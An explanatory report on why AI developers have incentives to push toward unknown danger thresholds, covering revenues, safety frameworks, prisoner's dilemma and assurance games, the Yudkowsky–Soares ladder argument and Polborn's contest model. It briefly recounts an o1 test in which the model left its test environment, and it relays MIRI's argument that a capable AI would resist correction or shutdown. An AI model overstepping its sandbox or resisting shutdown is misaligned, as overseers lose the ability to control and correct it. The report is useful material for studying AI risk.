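# Why AI developers have incentives to approach dangerous capability thresholds

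## Background: the race, the thresholds and two simple games

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models expect to earn more as those models improve. Some of the abilities that customers pay for could also do great harm. A model that finds security flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief exploit them. There may be a level of capability at which AI causes a catastrophe. If nobody knows where that level lies, each company has a reason to make its models slightly more capable, and competition may strengthen that reason. Economists, policy researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how accurate this description is and what would change the situation.

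### The companies and what they sell

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026, four American companies are usually counted as frontier developers: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* treats the same four as the top of the industry. Chinese developers trail them, mostly with models that anyone can download and run.

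These companies mainly sell access to their models, by subscription or by the amount of use. Anthropic carries no advertising, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models, according to the prospectus it filed before offering shares to the public (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the following three months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The prospectus also lists a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz attributes this loss to an accounting effect, because the company had to revalue notes that convert into shares when its shares rose. OpenAI's sales run at about $50 billion a year, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. You and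 Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimated that the two companies' combined annual pace of sales rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this money depends on capability. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz blames partly on customers' dislike of several of its recent models and partly on the quality of OpenAI's new model, Astra. That is what one would expect if buyers move to whichever model is best. But OpenAI released Astra in September, and its annualized revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A better model evidently does not bring in more money immediately.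 In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead mostly to its early attention to business customers.

The same Axios piece put Anthropic in "pole position" in a "race", a word that people who watch this market readily use. One reason is that AI companies have taken on large financial obligations and need their sales to keep growing to meet them. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power, by Rijo's count, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Another reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. If that works, a small lead today could become a large one, and on Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic has told investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A third reason is competition with China.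 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials fear Chinese developers would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. Even the employees who petitioned in 2026 for a coordinated slowdown cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could go first.

### Danger thresholds and policy thresholds

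People use "threshold" for two things that are easy to confuse. The danger threshold is the capability level at which catastrophe follows or becomes likely, whether or not anyone knows where that level is. A policy threshold is a capability level that a company or regulator writes down in advance as requiring stronger safeguards or a halt.

Most policy thresholds come from company safety frameworks. In each one, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets levels for them, and states what it will do when a model reaches each level. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Companies began writing the frameworks voluntarily, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

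OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good specimen. It covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each of three areas it sets a "High" and a "Critical" level:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat with no human involved |
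| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

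A model at the High threshold needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against severe harm before release. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

In 2026 a model reached the upper level for the first time. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and strengthened its protections. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the new safeguards made the risk low enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model broadly, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities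 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). A developer can therefore judge a model safe enough to sell even when it is past a policy threshold. Whether OpenAI's judgment was right depends on the danger threshold, and the framework cannot settle that question.

A danger can also exist where a company has set no threshold. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for capabilities that it can measure, among other conditions, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure has no level. Companies also revise the thresholds they set. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July, and the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Revising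 a document does not move the danger threshold itself, though better defenses might.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the argument about AI races uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are two developers, A and B. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or push on to a more capable model. A player's payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about.

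The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the market is worth 20 points. If both developers make the same choice, they split it 10 and 10. If only one pushes on, it takes 14 and leaves the other 6. Each push also adds some chance of a catastrophe, which costs each developer 2 points on average, whoever did the pushing. A developer that pushes on alone therefore ends with 14 − 2 = 12, and its rival with 6 − 2 = 4. If both push on, each has 10 − 4 = 6. In each cell A's payoff comes first:

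| | B holds back | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A pushes on** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 12 by pushing on. If B pushes on, A gets 4 by holding back and 6 by pushing on. Pushing on is 2 points better for A in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both push on and get 6 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back.

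This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A developer that switches to holding back drops from 6 to 4. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer can move from 10 to 12 by pushing on. A game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, is called a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not help, since each developer gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. A penalty would help. For example, a fine of 3 points for pushing on reduces the 12 to 9 and the 6 to 3, which makes holding back the better choice whatever the other developer does.

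The table leaves out most of the harm. An external cost is harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. When A pushes on, the added danger lowers B's payoff by 2 points, which is an external cost. B's lost sales usually don't count as one, because that money moves from one company to the other. The larger share of the external cost falls on people outside the game. Suppose each push does an average of 50 points of harm to the rest of the world. All eight numbers in the table would stay the same, and so would the developers' choices.

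A developer can impose an external cost without having a rival. For example, a developer with the whole market to itself might be able to earn 4 more points by pushing on, at a risk worth 2 points to itself and 50 to everyone else. If it counts only its own payoff, it pushes on. Competition can make this problem worse, but removing competitors would not eliminate it.

### The assurance game

This game has the same market as the previous one and changes only the danger. It assumes that the first push brings most of the danger, because a model able to cause a catastrophe is nearly as dangerous when one company has it as when two do. The first push lowers each developer's score by 5 points on average, and a second push lowers it by only 1 more. A developer that pushes on alone ends with 14 − 5 = 9 and its rival with 6 − 5 = 1. If both push on, each ends with 10 − 6 = 4.

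| | B holds back | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
| **A pushes on** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 9 by pushing on, so A prefers to hold back. If B pushes on, A gets 1 by holding back and 4 by pushing on, so A prefers to push on. B faces the same payoffs, so each developer's best choice now depends on what the other does. The game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and get 10 each, and one where both push on and get 4 each. A developer that switches alone from either one does worse, and both developers prefer the first. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers restraint if the others restrain themselves and pushes on only if it doesn't trust them to.

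A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B holding back. Holding back gives A an average payoff of 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. Pushing on gives 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 5*p*. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is above three quarters. A developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back will still push on, and both can end up with 4 although neither wanted to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back gives 4 + 6*p* and pushing on gives 6 + 6*p*, so pushing on is better however much A trusts B.

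Public discussion often conflates the two games. Axios calls the developers' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, while anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That reasoning applies to both tables. They differ in what a developer would do if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Martin also uses the prisoner's dilemma label, but describes companies that do not want to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage, which sounds much more like the second table.

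In its written policy, Anthropic also expresses the preferences of a player in an assurance game. The company describes a "collective action problem" and declines to bind itself alone to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. But it promises that, given strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model has contained catastrophic risk, it will match their precautions and delay its own work until it can. These preferences are easy to profess, since a company that intended to continue regardless would have reason to write the same thing.

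### The positions and where they part

Both tables assume that the developers know how much danger each push adds. Much of the dispute begins when they do not. The main positions are these:

- On the threshold account, rewards rise with capability up to an unknown danger threshold, so that each further step tempts the developer, with or without rivals.
- On the prisoner's dilemma account, each developer trades safety for speed whatever the others do, though all of them would prefer mutual restraint.
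- On the arms race account, developers and the states behind them push on because they fear a rival's lead more than the technology.
- On the coordination account, the developers are in an assurance game and would hold back if they could trust one another to do so.
- Some writers hold that competition can reward safety, because unsafe products cost a company customers and standing.
- Others think the race is overstated, and that being first matters less than the companies and their investors suppose.

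The accounts differ on three questions. The first is whether rewards keep rising as capability nears danger. The threshold account requires this, but anyone who thinks the market rewards safety has reason to doubt it. The second is whether anyone can locate the danger threshold in advance, since a developer that knew where it was could stop short of it. The third is whether developers ever hold back when pushing ahead would benefit them. In a prisoner's dilemma they should not, unless something changes the payoffs, while in an assurance game good evidence that a rival is holding back could be enough.

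## The threshold account: rewards that rise until an unknown danger point

The threshold account comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about advanced AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. They are best known for claiming that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. A reader who doubts that prediction can still accept their account of incentives, which assumes only that rewards rise as AI becomes more capable and that there is a danger threshold at an unknown distance.

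### The ladder and the gold machine

Near the end of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), in a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung except the top one multiplies a company's money by five, from $10 billion to $50 billion, then to $250 billion and $1.25 trillion. If any company reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say whether the next rung of AI progress is the fatal one or just makes somebody rich. They conclude that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die".

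The danger point could come before superintelligence. In another passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a weaker AI might be enough if it could build a better AI, which built a better one, and so on. They do not know how capable the first AI would have to be. It might have to be smarter than a human, or many dumber ones might manage it if they ran for long enough.

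Yudkowsky had used a similar analogy in early 2023, in an interview with Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman for the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, transcribed in *Full Transcript* (2023). He began with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that this was incredibly unlikely and went ahead. He compared AI to a nuclear weapon that people can make out of laundry detergent. The machines "spit out gold" as people build them bigger, until one is big enough to set the sky on fire, and nobody can work out that size in advance.

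Hoffman took this to mean that people might set off the disaster by using ChatGPT too much. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that people can run an existing model any number of times and that the danger comes from building a more powerful one. He added that if one system turns out not to kill everyone, its makers will build another meant to produce more gold.

In the story, nobody can calculate the fatal quantity of detergent. Yudkowsky thought that if every scientist could, and all got the same answer, politicians might just manage to ban that quantity, even though smaller ones still produced gold. He did not expect a minor disaster to provide the warning instead. In the same interview, he predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people. If he is right, a company that has built increasingly powerful systems without disaster has learned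 little about whether the next one will be safe. Anyone who expects smaller disasters to come first has reason to be more hopeful, since developers would then get some warning.

### Why rewards might grow near danger

In the thought experiment, the money grows fivefold because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate it. There are four main possible reasons why real AI models would become more valuable as they become more dangerous.

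The same skill can be both useful and harmful. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay by Yudkowsky, Soares and several colleagues, argues that an AI has no separate machinery for bad behaviour that its developer could find and remove. Behaviour that looks like power-seeking in one setting would pass for "good hustle" in another. Soares gave an example in Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. In 2024 OpenAI tested a model called o1 on a hacking exercise in which it had to steal secret files from several servers. The testers had accidentally left one server switched off. The model found a way out of the test environment, started the server, and added a command to output the file. A customer with a broken server would value that resourcefulness, but OpenAI had not meant the model to be able to leave the test environment.

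A developer may produce the harmful skill without looking for it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model.

Autonomy also makes a model both more valuable and more dangerous. A chatbot that answers questions saves its user some time, but the user still has to do the job. An AI that can work alone for a week could replace a salaried employee. Soares told Mounk that a developer might well create a very lazy AI that never hurt anyone, but it would not sell, and the developer would train another that did more. To finish a long task, an AI has to keep going when it meets obstacles. MIRI argues that a sufficiently capable AI would treat people who try to correct it or shut it down as obstacles too. Buyers also pay for autonomy so that they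 don't have to supervise the work, but a supervisor might have caught the problem.

A developer whose AI speeds up AI research can sell it to other companies as a software engineer and also use it to build the next model sooner. The second use is also the source of the danger, because each improvement could make the AI better at finding further improvements, and its capability might grow far beyond anyone's ability to control it. When Yudkowsky described his disaster scenario to Adams and Hoffman, the ability to write the next AI was his most obvious example of a critical threshold.

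The fourth candidate depends more on the arithmetic of reliability than on MIRI's arguments. Suppose a job has twenty steps, mistakes are independent, and nobody corrects them. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time, so somebody has to check everything. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. With those last few points of reliability, the AI can replace an employee instead of assisting one, and the employer saves the whole salary instead of part of it. The same improvement could let an AI complete a harmful project. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology similarly distinguish between helping a beginner and doing the whole job unaided.

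None of this shows that rewards jump just before the danger threshold. Useful skills and autonomy probably become more valuable and more dangerous over a long stretch, including many steps that turn out to be harmless. The reliability argument applies to one job at a time, and AI will master short jobs before long ones, so a developer's total revenue might rise smoothly even if each customer sees a sudden change. Research automation links reward to danger most closely, because the ability that would most increase a developer's output is also the one that MIRI expects to lead to superintelligence.

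### One developer without rivals

The incentive to take the next step is easiest to calculate for a developer with no rivals. Let *V* be what its future profits are worth today if it stays at its current capability level. The next step multiplies that value by *m*. The hazard *h* is the chance that the next step triggers the catastrophe, given that no earlier step has. If the catastrophe happens, the developer loses its business and suffers a private loss *L*, the money value that the people in charge put on their own lives and anything else they personally care about.

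On average, taking the step is worth (1 − *h*)*mV* − *hL*, while staying put is worth *V*. Rearranging the comparison shows that the step pays whenever

*h* < (*m* − 1)*V* / (*mV* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the highest hazard that the developer will tolerate. Here it is for *m* = 5, as on the ladder, with all amounts in billions of dollars:

| Value of the business now (*V*) | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1,000 | *L* = 1,000,000 |
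|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 3.8% | 0.004% |
| 50 | 80% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 250 | 80% | 44% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the private loss is $1 trillion. A developer worth $10 billion would refuse a step with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Once it was worth $250 billion, it would accept a 40% chance, because the possible gain has grown from $40 billion to $1 trillion while the private loss has stayed the same. In the first column, the people in charge care only about the business, and they would take almost any step that leaves them a 20% chance of survival.

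A smaller reward also lowers the hazard a developer would tolerate. If the next step only doubled the business, the developer worth $250 billion would tolerate a hazard of 17% instead of 44%, and if the step added nothing, the developer would tolerate no hazard.

This rule leaves out the value of being able to climb again after each step. Suppose that the top rung is equally likely to be any of the next ten, and that the private loss is still $1 trillion. A developer worth $10 billion that climbs one rung has a 90% chance of being worth $50 billion and a 10% chance of catastrophe, for an expected value of minus $55 billion. The expected value rises to zero for two rungs and $575 billion for three. So a developer that would stay where it is if it considered only the next step will start climbing if it thinks three steps ahead, accepting a 30% chance of killing everyone.

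In the last column of the table, the developer has to count everybody's losses, so *L* is $1 quadrillion, or about $125,000 for each of the eight billion people alive. Even this low value for a life reduces the hazard that a developer worth $250 billion will tolerate from 44% to about 0.1%. Any step with a hazard between those two figures is worthwhile for a developer that counts only its own losses, even though it is a terrible bargain for the world. The difference comes from the external cost, which courts could not make the developer pay afterwards because nobody would be alive to sue.

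It is a little unfair to count the world's losses but only the developer's gains, since customers and patients may benefit from better AI by much more than they pay for it. But even if the total benefit were ten times the developer's own, the tolerable hazard would rise only to about 1%.

The calculation also counts every dollar equally. That suits a company that answers to investors better than it suits a person, because another billion dollars means less to somebody who already has a hundred billion. Economists often model this with the logarithm of wealth, which makes each fivefold increase equally satisfying however rich the person already is. Suppose the catastrophe is just bad enough that somebody with $10 billion still tolerates a hazard of 3.8%. With $50 billion the same person tolerates 3.7%, and with $250 billion 3.5%. Success now makes them slightly more careful instead of more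 reckless, because they have more to lose and the next fivefold increase is no more satisfying than the last.

The incentive therefore depends on what the people in charge want the money for. Someone who wants a comfortable life has very little reason to go from $250 billion to $1.25 trillion, but someone who wants to pay for the next model, or to decide how AI changes the world, may value the last billion as much as the first.

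### The authors' doubts about incentives

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that incentives are the main reason most AI companies keep building more capable systems. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), their online supplement to the book, describes the cynical explanation that developers assume somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so they might as well get rich before they die. They think this sort of explanation is overdone, but they find "a grain of truth" in it and quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he worked on it, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

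Another explanation starts from the long history of inventors who harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Valier had nothing to gain from misjudging his engine, and AI developers may also simply be mistaken about how dangerous their systems are.

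Optimism is one source of error, since people who found companies tend to overestimate their chances and people planning large projects tend to underestimate the difficulties. A contractor who has built many bridges can at least check how often they ran late, but AI developers have no such record because nobody has ever built a superintelligence. There is also a selection effect. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the people who really understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and that those who did had found a way to convince themselves it would be fine.

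Another source is habituation, in which people get used to a risk and stop noticing how large it is. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. That is at least ten thousand times the engineers' limit, for a much worse outcome. Such figures are guesses, but the comparison holds even if they are inexact.

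The best evidence for habituation comes from medicine. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists studied safety extensively during that period, but they had got used to a death rate that looked good beside the rest of medicine, and they regarded each death as unavoidable. In the 1980s they reduced the rate by a factor of a hundred with a simple set of monitoring standards. This is a more useful precedent than Valier's rocket because it involves a whole profession, although the people who build a fatal AI could not count the deaths and improve afterwards, as anaesthetists did.

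Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many developers don't quite believe what they say about the danger. They borrow the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" for a statement made without the feelings that should accompany it. Their example is a remark from before OpenAI's founding that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They think someone picturing the deaths of their own friends would not talk like that. In 2015 a warning about the end of the world could sound visionary and attract worried donors, and nothing like ChatGPT had yet made the danger feel real.

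Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, cites a comment by Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI's goals in line with people's. Hubinger wrote that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. To Wennerberg it sounded like "a fun little factoid". But tone is poor evidence of belief, since someone who has lived with a fear for years may well mention it calmly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026, had no doubt that these colleagues meant it. In his resignation thread, quoted in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

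Much of the psychology is guesswork, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly present it that way, though they did speak to many of the founders before the companies existed. The stopping rule still applies, but the psychology changes the numbers that go into it. Optimism lowers the hazard that a developer thinks it faces, and a death that nobody can really imagine adds little to *L*. Even a developer worth $250 billion that counted the whole world's losses, and would therefore accept no more than a 0.1% hazard, would take the next step if it had persuaded itself that the hazard was 0.05%. Making the step less profitable might stop a developer that understands the danger and is tempted by the money, though it would do much less to stop one that thinks the step is safe.

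### Would anyone risk their own death for money?

Many people doubt that AI developers would keep approaching an unknown danger point, because the developers would die too. They think no rational person would take that risk, however much money the next step offered.

This is true if the risk is high enough. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon. A developer who expected a 90% hazard from the next step would refuse it even with *L* = 0, because 90% is above the 80% limit in the first column. People are tempted to climb the ladder only if they think the next step will probably be all right, either because the top seems further up or because they trust their own safety work.

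Most developers seem to be in that position. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% covers the technology's whole development, which comes to between 2% and 6% a step if spread evenly over five steps. A developer worth $50 billion with a private loss of $1 trillion would accept up to 16%. It isn't irrational to accept a small risk to one's own life for a large enough reward. People take dangerous jobs for extra pay, and someone who refused every chance of death could not drive to work. But a developer who accepts this risk also imposes it on everyone else, and they haven't agreed to it.

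A person who values their own life much more highly would still refuse. If catastrophe would be a private loss of $1 quadrillion, even a 2% risk of it is far too much for a developer worth $250 billion. Money alone cannot explain why such a person would keep advancing. They must also be optimistic about the danger or believe in it without feeling it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* also mentions a few people who might find extinction acceptable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed everyone and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this view as uncommon.

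Some critics doubt that the executives believe in the danger. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx regards talk of an AI apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products sound more powerful. If Marx is right, developers privately think the hazard is close to zero. That would explain why they carry on, but it would not make the next step any safer.

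Fear of death also holds people back only if stopping would make them safer. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an OpenAI researcher who expects the company to destroy the world with or without their help, and expects Google to do it if OpenAI shuts down. Resigning would cost this researcher a six- or seven-figure salary and save nobody. The head of a company with no rivals could not reason this way, because if that company stopped advancing, nobody would reach the danger point.

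## What rivals do when the danger point is unknown

Most AI developers have rivals, as did the builders of the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the air, an idea Yudkowsky later borrowed for his story about the gold machines. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took it seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. The Americans thought that Germany was also working on a bomb, so giving up might mean losing the war. Compton's first reaction was that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he later decided that he would stop the project if the chance of vaporizing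 the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

The three-in-a-million limit may be a legend. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in another interview that he had checked Teller's idea in 1942 and found it incredibly unlikely, but that Compton never saw his calculations (published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, 2015). Bethe rejected the three-in-a-million figure, writing in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible".

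In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the economist Mattias Polborn (2025) starts from the wartime dilemma and calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could bound the risk so exactly. In any one simulation the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't, so the relevant risk is that the physicists picked the wrong model. Bomb designers did sometimes pick the wrong one. A later hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated, because they had neglected the contribution of one lithium isotope. For the atmosphere, though, physicists had good reasons for confidence. Bethe (1946) pointed out that the particles would have less energy than particles routinely used in laboratories, and that stars contain the same elements at much higher temperatures without exploding. AI developers have no comparable theory or observations from nature to rely on.

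### The choice and the contest

Polborn's game has *N* players, each developing its own version of the same risky technology. Each player chooses a number *x*, from zero to some maximum, that sets how loose the limits on its technology are. For AI, *x* is "a measure of what the AI is allowed to do independently". A higher *x* makes the technology stronger and more dangerous.

The danger threshold is the same value of *x* for every developer. All of them suffer the catastrophe if any of them reaches it, and there is no catastrophe otherwise. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but the developers agree on the probability, *F*(*x*), that it lies at or below *x*. This probability is zero up to some level that is certainly safe, and then it rises. It never reaches 100%, because even an AI with no limits might be harmless. Since one developer can cause the catastrophe, the total risk is *F* at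 the loosest limits anyone chooses.

Developers that survive compete for a prize. Each one's chance of winning is its own *x*ᵅ divided by the sum of all the survivors' *x*ᵅ, where *x* is how loose a developer's limits are. The exponent α is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small lead raises a competitor's chance of winning. At α = 0, all survivors have the same chance, whatever their limits. A developer whose limits are 10% looser than its only rival's wins 57% of the time at α = 3 and 95% of the time at α = 30. These percentages can also represent market shares.

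The catastrophe costs each developer 1, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and the prize is worth π. On average, then, a developer gets

(1 − *F*) × (chance of winning) × π − *F*

A developer with π = 0.1 thinks winning is a tenth as good as the catastrophe is bad, so it would accept a risk of up to 9% in exchange for certain victory. Compton's first reaction, that no victory would have justified any risk, corresponds to π = 0.

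The catastrophe in Polborn's model could be extinction, or AI replacing most jobs too quickly. Polborn also applies the model to criminal gangs fighting over a city. Each gang gains by being more violent than the others, until the violence is bad enough that the government cracks down on all of them.

### Why nobody stays behind

Suppose that developer A has chosen limits that bring a 5% risk of catastrophe, while developer B's limits would bring a risk of only 4%. B's extra caution doesn't make anyone safer, because A can cause the catastrophe without B, so the total risk is still 5%. But the caution does reduce B's chance of winning, which is 34% if α is 3 and risk is proportional to *x*. If B loosens its limits to match A's, its chance rises to 50% and the total risk remains 5%.

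Catching up to the leader doesn't make the catastrophe any likelier, so even a developer that dreads it has a reason to catch up. Only a developer that puts no value on winning would be indifferent. In equilibrium, therefore, all developers choose the same level, leaving aside equilibria in which they choose at random.

AI developers face what economists call a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) retells the story Jack Hirshleifer used to introduce the problem in 1983. On Anarchia, a flat island with no government, every citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along their own piece of coast. If the sea gets over one dike, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dike determines everyone's safety. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*,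 wrote this as *X* = min *xᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is each person's contribution and *X* is the protection they all get. Like an islander who builds higher than the neighbours, a developer that is more careful than its rivals wastes the extra work, but it also loses ground to those rivals.

The most eager developer determines how far everyone goes. A common level can last only if no developer wants to exceed it. Exceeding it improves a developer's chance of winning, which matters more to a developer with a high π, but also makes catastrophe more likely, which is equally bad for all of them. The developer with the highest π is therefore the first to want to exceed the level, and if it is content to stay there, so are the rest. If the most eager of ten developers stayed just as eager, making the other nine more afraid of catastrophe would change nothing. A cautious company also can't make the contest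 safer by entering it, because it will end up matching the most eager developer.

### How much risk the developers accept

Imagine that all the developers are at the same level and the most eager one considers loosening its limits by another 1%. Its chance of winning rises by about α(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points, which is 0.75 points for two developers with α = 3. But the risk of catastrophe rises too. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1, plus the π/*N* that it could otherwise expect from the contest. The extra 1% is not worthwhile if

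[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × απ / (1 + π/*N*) ≤ ε

Here π is how much the most eager developer values the prize, and ε, which Polborn calls the survival elasticity, is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when *x* rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in *x* lowers that chance from 60% to 58.8%, it has fallen by 2% of its value, so ε is 2.

At any level that is certainly safe, ε is zero and the condition fails, so two or more developers that want the prize will always go past the last safe level if the technology allows it. They stop only where the added danger of loosening a little more outweighs the advantage. If α is very high, there may be no such point, and they go to the maximum however little they care about winning. A prize a hundred times smaller gives them almost as much incentive if the contest is a hundred times more decisive.

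Polborn's numerical example makes the risk proportional to *x*. In that case ε is the risk divided by the chance of survival, and the lowest risk at which the condition holds is

1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*) / (απ)]

This formula rules out small increases in *x*, but with more than two developers a big leap can pay where a small step doesn't. Suppose that ten developers with π = 0.1 and α = 30 have stopped where the formula puts them, at a risk of 21.1%. One that loosens its limits by 10% raises the risk to 23.2%, but its chance of winning jumps from 10% to 66%, so the leap is worth it. Polborn also gives a stricter condition that covers leaps of every size. The table shows the lowest equilibrium risk by both methods, with π = 0.1 throughout:

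| Developers | α = 3, small steps only | α = 3, any leap | α = 30, small steps only | α = 30, any leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34% |

In the pair with α = 30, either developer would accept at most a 9% risk for certain victory, yet both are running a 41.7% risk for an even chance of it. Each has an expected payoff of −0.39, which is worse than the 0 it would get from surviving and losing for certain. Both would be better off if one gave up the prize and the other kept its technology safe. But if one developer merely drops out, the risk stays at the level its rival has set.

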